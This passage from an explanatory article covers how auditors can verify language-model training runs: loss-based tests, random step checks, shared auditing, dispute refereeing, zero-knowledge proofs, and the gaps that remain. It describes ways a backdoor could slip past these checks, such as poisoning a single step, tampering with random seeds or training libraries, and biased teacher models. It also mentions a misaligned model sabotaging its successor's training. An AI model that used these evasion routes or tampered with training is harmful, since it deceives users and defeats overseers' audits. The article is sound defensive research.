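The verifier calculates how much M rises from checkpoint i − 1 to checkpoint i. The rise should be unusually large for documents from segment i, unless the trainer invented the checkpoint. The verifier can sample 100 documents from the segment and count those for which M rises by more than the median for the whole training set. If the declared order is false, the count should be about 50, and a count of 70 or more would happen by chance only about once in 25,000 tries.

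A similar calculation gives an upper bound on how much of the declared text the trainer skipped. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should have rises as low as the lowest tenth of held-out rises. If only 2% of a segment's documents have rises that low, the trainer skipped at most about 20% of the segment.

These tests require four loss calculations for each document in a 1% sample, and each calculation takes about a third as much compute as training on the document. Together they use 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%, of the compute used for training. On top of this, the verifier must retrain any suspicious segments, plus a few random ones for comparison.

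Choi and colleagues tried this on Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters and on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained for 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

| What the dishonest trainer did | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joined the start of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no memory of text from before the join |
| Hid the jump by inserting mixtures of two checkpoints | The recent-text test, with a 1% sample |
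| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's text | The estimate of skipped text |
| Added undeclared text to one segment (50% more web text, or 5% more text in the form of code) | An unusually large change in the weights, then retraining |

They don't give overall error rates because they left the choice of thresholds to future work. On the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, the estimate of skipped text was too loose to be useful, and the recent-text effect faded near the end of training. The effect was still clear in the 1-billion-parameter model.

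The last row matters most to an auditor looking for planted behavior. The recent-text test can't detect undeclared documents, because the verifier doesn't have them to test. Retraining detected them, but the additions were large. Five percent of a GPT-2 segment is about 25 million tokens, while 250 poisoned documents of the average length in Souly and colleagues' experiments total about 420,000 tokens. The method can't yet catch additions this small, or small direct edits to the weights, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

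### How many steps a verifier has to check

Exact replay needs no tolerance, but a verifier who replays only some of the steps may still miss the ones that the trainer altered. Suppose the trainer altered t steps and the verifier checks each step with probability f. The chance of missing any one altered step is 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵗ.

| Altered steps | Chance of detection if the verifier checks 1% | Chance of detection if the verifier checks 10% | Share to check for a 95% chance of detection |
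|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 2 | 2% | 19% | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.997% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | Almost 100% | 0.3% |

Random checks are therefore very good at catching a trainer who cheated throughout the run, for example by using a different dataset, but they can easily miss a backdoor inserted in a single step. An attacker could edit the weights in one step, or fit 250 poisoned documents into one of OPEN-1B's 4.7-million-token steps. A backdoor from a single step might not survive the rest of training, but the attacker could choose a step near the end. If the attacker instead spread the documents over 250 steps, randomly checking 1.2% of all steps would give a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned step.

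The trainer must publish the hashes before learning which steps the verifier will check. Otherwise the trainer could behave honestly on those steps and cheat on the others. A fixed rule, such as always checking the last 1,000 steps, has the same problem.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects an altered step. If it detects one only with probability p, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − fp)ᵗ. With a loose numerical tolerance, p can be close to zero for a small edit, and then even checking every step is unlikely to reveal the edit.

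Even a low chance of detection may deter some trainers. A company that would lose its business if caught cheating might not accept a 10% risk, but an employee who plants a backdoor and expects to leave before anyone finds it might accept it.

### Sharing a run among many auditors

Auditors have to check nearly the whole run to reliably find a single altered step. Donaghy and colleagues suggest splitting the check among many people, each certifying a small part.

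Replaying all of OPEN-1B would take about 21,100 hours (2.4 years) on one H100 and cost about $42,000. Auditors can start only from published checkpoints, so the natural unit of work is a segment of 100 steps, and the run has about 810 of these. Most segments take 25 hours on one H100 and cost about $50, but the last 40 or so take twice as long because their steps contain twice as much text. If 810 auditors had one H100 each, they could cover the whole run in about two days.

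The auditors would have to coordinate which segments they check. If 810 auditors each chose one of the 810 segments at random, about 37% of the segments would go unchecked, and covering them all would take about 5,900 random choices on average.

Some auditors may also lie or make mistakes. Suppose that a tenth of them would report a match whatever they found, and that an organizer assigns each segment to k auditors at random. The expected number of segments with no honest auditor is then

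810 × 0.1ᵏ.

This is 81 with one auditor per segment, 0.8 with three, and 0.008 with five. Checking every segment five times would cost about $210,000. One honest auditor who reports a mismatch gives everyone else a reason to repeat that segment, so a majority vote isn't necessary.

The weak point is the assumption that only a tenth of the auditors are dishonest. If anyone can join, an attacker could register thousands of fake auditors. Ten universities that don't trust one another would probably be better than 4,000 strangers, and they could afford the computing. Each would need about 2,100 GPU-hours to check a tenth of the run, or 11 days on a machine with eight H100s.

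Replaying a run is much harder for bigger models. If Ai2 had trained Olmo 3 32B reproducibly and without any slowdown, replaying it would take 100 institutions, each running an eight-GPU machine for 72 days. A fivefold slowdown would extend that to a year.

### Settling a disagreement

Suppose one of these auditors reports a mismatch and the developer says the auditor made an error. A court or regulator may not have the computers to repeat even 100 steps, but it could act as the referee in Verde, a dispute procedure from Arun and colleagues. Verde adapts refereed delegation, which Canetti and colleagues developed for ordinary programs.

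Take the largest possible dispute, in which two parties disagree about the outcome of a whole run of 80,000 steps. Each sends the referee the hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first hash that differs, which narrows the dispute to 4,000 steps. Both parties then repeat only those steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 200 steps, then 10, then one. The amount that each has to repeat is at most

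1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19,

or about 5% of the run. With 100 checkpoints per round it falls to about 1%, but the parties must store more. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the weights alone take up 640 gigabytes in 20 checkpoints and 3.2 terabytes in 100.

The parties next list every operation in the disputed step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the declared model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to an earlier hash that both accepted. The referee has to run a calculation only if they agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the output, and then only for that single operation. The referee can split a large operation into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

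This works only with bitwise-reproducible arithmetic, since otherwise two honest parties could disagree. Someone other than the developer must also have repeated the training, so the total computation is at least double that of training once. If every party tells the same lie, there is no dispute and the referee can't detect it. Arun and colleagues add that parties who rent the same data center might share a fault without intending to. Verde is therefore most useful alongside shared auditing, where a dispute covers only one segment and the referee needs no GPUs.

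### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All these methods require the developer to show someone the data. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid this. As *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines it, the developer first commits to a dataset and a model by publishing short codes that fix their contents without revealing them. The developer then proves that correct training on that dataset produced that model, without revealing anything else about either.

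The trainer does this by turning the calculation into equations between polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. In the simplest case, two different polynomials of degree at most d are equal at no more than d points. If the verifier picks a point at random from F possibilities, a false equation passes with probability at most d/F. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang et al., 2025) uses a number system with F ≈ 2²⁵⁴, so the risk is practically zero. Some functions, such as exponentials, don't turn into simple equations, so the trainer instead proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table.

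A proof of training is quick to verify, but producing one takes the trainer an enormous amount of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, the largest of which, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds per training step to prove the training of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. The largest networks for which researchers have proved steps that update all the weights seem to have about 10 to 12 million parameters. Speeds vary widely even at that size. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that another system, zkDL, takes less than a second per step on a different 10-million-parameter network.

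In 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that such proofs cost at least 10,000 times as much as the computation itself. At that rate, proving a $6,000 run like the ordinary version of OPEN-1B would cost at least $60 million.

Liao and colleagues proved steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged, for much larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters. For the slowest model, one step on one example took 249 seconds to prove, plus 554 seconds to prepare the commitments, while checking the proof took under four seconds. If time grows in proportion to the length of the run, proving fine-tuning on 1,000 conversations would take about nine days on one A100 and cost less than $500. The company with the shopping assistant could afford that. But the proof would cover only the fine-tuning, so the employee could still have planted the behavior in the original weights.

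Liang and colleagues offer a kind of proof that takes less computation. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves how well the model does on it. They estimate that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Although they present the method as a proof of training, it doesn't show how the trainer made the model, and it would miss a backdoor unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger.

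These systems prove calculations on whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic is inefficient to express as equations. The developer would have to train in the same whole-number arithmetic for a proof to cover the released weights exactly. The verifier also has to know the training procedure, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

A proof that keeps the data secret also stops the auditor from reading it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a partial solution called ZkAudit. After proving the training run, the developer lets auditors request any calculation on the committed data and proves each result correct. For example, an auditor could ask how many conversations recommend each shop and might notice that Northgate comes up too often. Finding the phrase "before the long weekend" would be harder, because the auditor couldn't browse the conversations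 and would have to think of the right question.

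## What an exact rebuild leaves unverified

A model could still have a planted behavior even if auditors have replayed every step of its training run, matched every hash, and searched the published data without finding anything suspicious. They have not yet verified the random numbers, the tools that did the arithmetic, any other models that wrote or graded the data, or any changes made to the weights after training.

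### The random numbers

A trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, at least in simple models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for a trainer who secretly draws those numbers from a specially designed source. If the resulting classifier approves or refuses loan applications, anyone with a secret key can reverse its decision on any application by changing the application slightly. No efficient test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one, even if the trainer reveals the random numbers.

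The proofs cover two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. One uses cosines, and its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other uses a simpler function called a ReLU, and its proof assumes that finding a tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph is hard. In both, training adjusts only the output and leaves the hidden layer's random starting weights unchanged, whereas training a language model changes nearly all of its weights many thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training.

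An exact replay already removes most of this attacker's freedom. The attacker needs to control all the random numbers, but Gensyn could choose only the seed for OPEN-1B, because auditors can check that the starting weights follow from it. A developer who wants unusual starting weights has to try one seed after another. The patterns in the two proofs involve the whole hidden layer, so even 4.3 billion seeds would almost certainly be too few to produce such a pattern.

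A more practical trick is to train several models honestly and keep the one with a convenient quirk. If the quirk appears by chance in 5% of runs, 20 runs have a 64% chance of producing it at least once. This could be affordable in post-training, where developers make many versions anyway. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, picked checkpoints partly by informal "vibe tests", and merged two of them. These are legitimate choices, but an auditor who replayed only the chosen runs would not learn what the team rejected or why.

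Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies for tampered randomness. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers can generate them together, as long as at least one is honest. For a public model, a simple version is to take the seed from a source that nobody controls, such as a lottery draw or a service that publishes a new random number every minute:

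1. The developer publishes a hash h of the data, code and settings, and names a future draw.
2. The draw produces a number b.
3. Anyone can compute the seed, H(h, b), where H is a hash function, and the developer trains with it.

The developer has to finalize the data before learning b, so it can't choose the data and the seed to suit each other.

If people don't trust any single source, several organizations can each choose a number, publish its hash, and reveal the number only after all the hashes are public. The seed is a hash of all the numbers together. One honest participant is enough to make it unpredictable, but the last to reveal can work out the seed first and refuse to reveal their number, so the rules must cover refusals. The developer should also have to announce every run in advance, because otherwise it could abandon runs it didn't like and try again with a new seed.

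It is too late to do this for OPEN-1B. But its seed is 42, a number programmers often choose as a joke, so Gensyn is less likely to have searched for it.

Controlling the randomness also limits how well an attacker can hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who teach a model its trigger only through labeled examples, pairing some inputs with the bad response and others with a normal one. If ordinary training can teach the model the rule separating the two groups, an auditor with as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. If no efficient method can learn the rule, the attacker can't teach it to the model either.

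Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sets of models did no better than chance.

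The auditor still has to get examples of the trigger. An existing search tool usually found good enough examples for triggers that required several phrases at once, up to eight, but it was given the bad response to look for. The theorem also doesn't apply if the attacker tampers with the random numbers, edits the weights, or designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key. An exact replay with a public seed rules out the first two during training, but the published data could still contain inputs designed around a secret key.

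### The tools

A replay that uses the developer's own software can't expose tampering in that software. Ken Thompson described this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles and build each new version with the old one. Thompson imagined adding two pieces of code to a compiler. The first detects when the compiler is compiling the program that checks passwords and inserts a secret password that always works. The second detects when the compiler is compiling its own source code and inserts both pieces into the new version.

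The attacker builds this compiler once, then deletes both pieces from the source. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but the compiler people use still has both pieces and copies them into every new version of itself. A reproducible build doesn't reveal this, because everyone who builds with the bad compiler gets the same bad file.

David Wheeler's reply, called diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T an unrelated compiler for the same language. Write T(s) for the file that T produces from s. The auditor computes

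X₁ = T(s), then X₂ = X₁(s).

A and X₁ will usually be different files, because A and T choose different machine instructions. But if A is honest, both are correct translations of s, so they should do the same thing when they run. The honest A came from compiling s with itself, so X₂ should be identical to A. If it is, A contains nothing that isn't in its source, unless T has the same trick hidden in it. T can be slow, and it doesn't have to be trustworthy in other ways. Wheeler showed that the method works on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. (Someone still has to read s.)

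Training depends on many tools besides a compiler. Hatta's list includes the deep-learning framework, Nvidia's libraries, the GPU drivers and the chips. A malicious training library could detect that it was training a language model and secretly add the gradients from a few conversations about Northgate. Every replay with the same library would add the same gradients, so the hashes would match.

Comparing the weights that independent implementations produce would be a good check, and it is simpler than Wheeler's method. His method needs two rounds of compilation because untampered compilers can translate the same program differently. If a specification fixes the order and rounding of every operation, only one set of weights is correct, and two untampered libraries should both produce it without a second round.

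OPEN-1B has some of this protection. Donaghy and colleagues provide a tool for replaying its steps on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs, and both x86 and ARM processors. If someone had tampered with Nvidia's drivers or chips, a replay on Apple hardware should give a different hash. But every replay uses RepOps, Gensyn's own library, so tampering there could affect them all in the same way. The best remedy is for someone else to write a second library from a public specification. It could be slow and simple, and so easier to read, but checking a whole run with it would take a lot of computing time. Checking only a sample of steps would miss tampering that takes effect only occasionally.

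Another team also made an independent implementation, training a copy of Olmo 3 7B with different software on Google's chips. Because the copy's weights matched the original's only approximately, the comparison can't rule out a small hidden change in Ai2's tools.

Two libraries are less independent than they look if they share a compiler or a mathematical routine. AI models now write so much software that one model may also have written both. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor. A misaligned model that wrote both libraries could put the same flaw in each, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its secret code. Different teams should therefore write the libraries, with different coding models if they use any.

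### Other models that shaped the data

The replay also reuses the training documents without checking how they were produced. Other models generated many of Olmo 3's documents, and Ettinger and colleagues name most of the important models. In the table, "Think" is the version that reasons at length before answering, and "Instruct" is the version that answers directly.

| Stage | Other models | What they did |
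|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | Qwen3, Qwen2.5 32B | Rewrote mathematics pages and wrote questions about Wikipedia passages |
| Midtraining | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Turned Reddit discussions into quiz questions, and wrote or edited examples of reasoning |
| Long documents | OLMo 2 32B | Wrote exercises to insert into scientific papers |
| Fine-tuning (Think) | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 | Wrote reasoning and answers |
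| Fine-tuning (Think) | GPT-4.1 | Wrote tests that decided which computer programs to keep |
| Preference tuning (Think) | Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 0.6B | Wrote the better and worse answer in each pair |
| Reinforcement learning (Think) | Qwen3 32B | Graded chat answers |
| Fine-tuning (Instruct) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | Wrote examples of using tools such as web search |

OLMo 2 has published training data, unlike Alibaba's Qwen models and QwQ and OpenAI's GPT models and o4-mini. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2's preference data included answers from other models with permissive licenses.

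Ettinger and colleagues label about 57% of the midtraining tokens as synthetic, though this includes 5 billion tokens from a dataset built with templates. Closed models, including Google's Gemini, wrote or edited about 8 billion of the 100 billion tokens, which is about 19,000 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for a backdoor. QwQ-32B wrote roughly three-quarters of the 2.25 million answers used to fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter Think model.

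DeepSeek R1 generated the answers to the chat and safety prompts. Its training data included text by Pliny the Liberator that let users get past its guardrails. R1's answers probably didn't pass this weakness on to Olmo, because the prompts were unlikely to contain Pliny's trigger. But nobody outside DeepSeek can search R1's data for other planted text.

Preference tuning is harder to audit by reading the training data. Training an early 7-billion-parameter Olmo model directly on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it instead to prefer those answers to Qwen3 0.6B's raised the score to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues think the model learns more from the difference between the two answers than from the quality of the better one. If the larger Qwen model slightly preferred some shop and the smaller one did not, this stage could teach Olmo that preference even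 if each answer looked harmless.

A grader can influence a model without writing any of its training text. About a fifth of the prompts in the Think model's reinforcement learning were general chat, and Qwen3 32B scored each answer to these from 0 to 1. If Qwen had a hidden bias that slightly raised the scores of answers mentioning Northgate, Olmo would learn to mention Northgate more often.

The Olmo team filtered the fine-tuning data for signs of its origin, for example by removing answers that named other developers or whose reasoning had too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. These filters catch visible traces, but subliminal learning can pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it.

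The best available remedy is to repeat the affected stage with unrelated teachers and graders and see whether a suspicious behavior remains. Developers should also record each teacher's exact version, instructions and random numbers. An auditor could then rerun a downloadable model such as QwQ-32B to check that it wrote the text. Without this check, the Northgate employee could write conversations by hand and label them as QwQ's. With a closed model, the check is possible only while the company still offers the same version.

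A developer could instead avoid text written by models. OPEN-1B's corpus comes fairly close, since it consists of public web pages, code, and scientific and mathematical text. But recent web pages may include chatbot output, and models helped choose the pages. One classifier, trained on scores that Meta's Llama 3 gave other pages, rated them for educational value. The Pile, the 2020 corpus behind Pythia, probably contains less model-written text because it is older.

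Neither corpus is enough to make a modern assistant. Writing 2.25 million fine-tuning answers by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 560 person-years. Leaving the model-written text out instead hurts performance. When the Olmo team removed instruction and reasoning examples from an early midtraining mix, the average score fell from 50.7 to 48.8, and the mathematics score from 48.7 to 43.1.

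Reinforcement learning sometimes needs no teacher models in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a version of Olmo 3 7B for mathematics by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with a fixed rule to check the answers. However, the base model had already learned from other teacher models in midtraining.

### From the audited weights to the copy people use

An audit applies to one set of files, and an attacker could replace them afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums and signed checkpoints as the best defense against this swap. The auditor publishes a hash of every file in the release, including the chat template, and users compare these with the hashes of the files they download. For OPEN-1B, an auditor would have to hash the weights separately, because the hashes from training also cover the optimizer state.

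Hashes are little use if an attacker controls the page that lists them, because the attacker can replace both the model and the hashes. To prevent this, the auditor signs the list with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge it without the secret one. A signature proves who approved the files, but the approval itself may be wrong. The Northgate employee could sign a poisoned model if they could use the company's key. Requiring signatures from several independent auditors would make it much harder to get such a model accepted.

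The shopping assistant's customers can't check any hashes, because the model runs on the company's computers. Some processors can sign a statement listing the files they have loaded, which would help customers who trust the chip's manufacturer. Otherwise, an auditor has to inspect the company's servers.

Even an honest company may not run the audited weights unchanged. Many people use models compressed by rounding each weight, perhaps from 16 bits to 4. Rounding changes the hash and can change the behavior. If weights are rounded to whole numbers, for example, 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1. Many different models therefore turn into the same compressed model, and an attacker could look for one that behaves well until someone compresses it. Auditors can repeat the compression with little compute and compare hashes, but they should also test the compressed model.

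A fine-tuned model needs a new audit, because the new data can introduce new behavior. If the company uses LoRA, it can store its changes in a separate file from the original weights, so users can still check the original weights against the old hash. The auditor then only has to examine the changes and the data used to train them, and then test the combined model.

A company's own fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary training no longer changes it. An exact rebuild would expose this particular trick, because the rewritten weights would not match the rebuilt ones.

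A company can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights by adding a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The Northgate employee could write, "Before a long weekend, recommend Northgate," and every hash of the weights would still match. Kaneko's theorem therefore assumes that the auditor can see the system prompt and other settings as well as the weights. It also excludes backdoors that rely on an outside service, such as a search tool that hides cheaper shops from the shopping assistant. The company would have to show the auditor the prompt and the tools in use on its servers, and do so again whenever it changed them.
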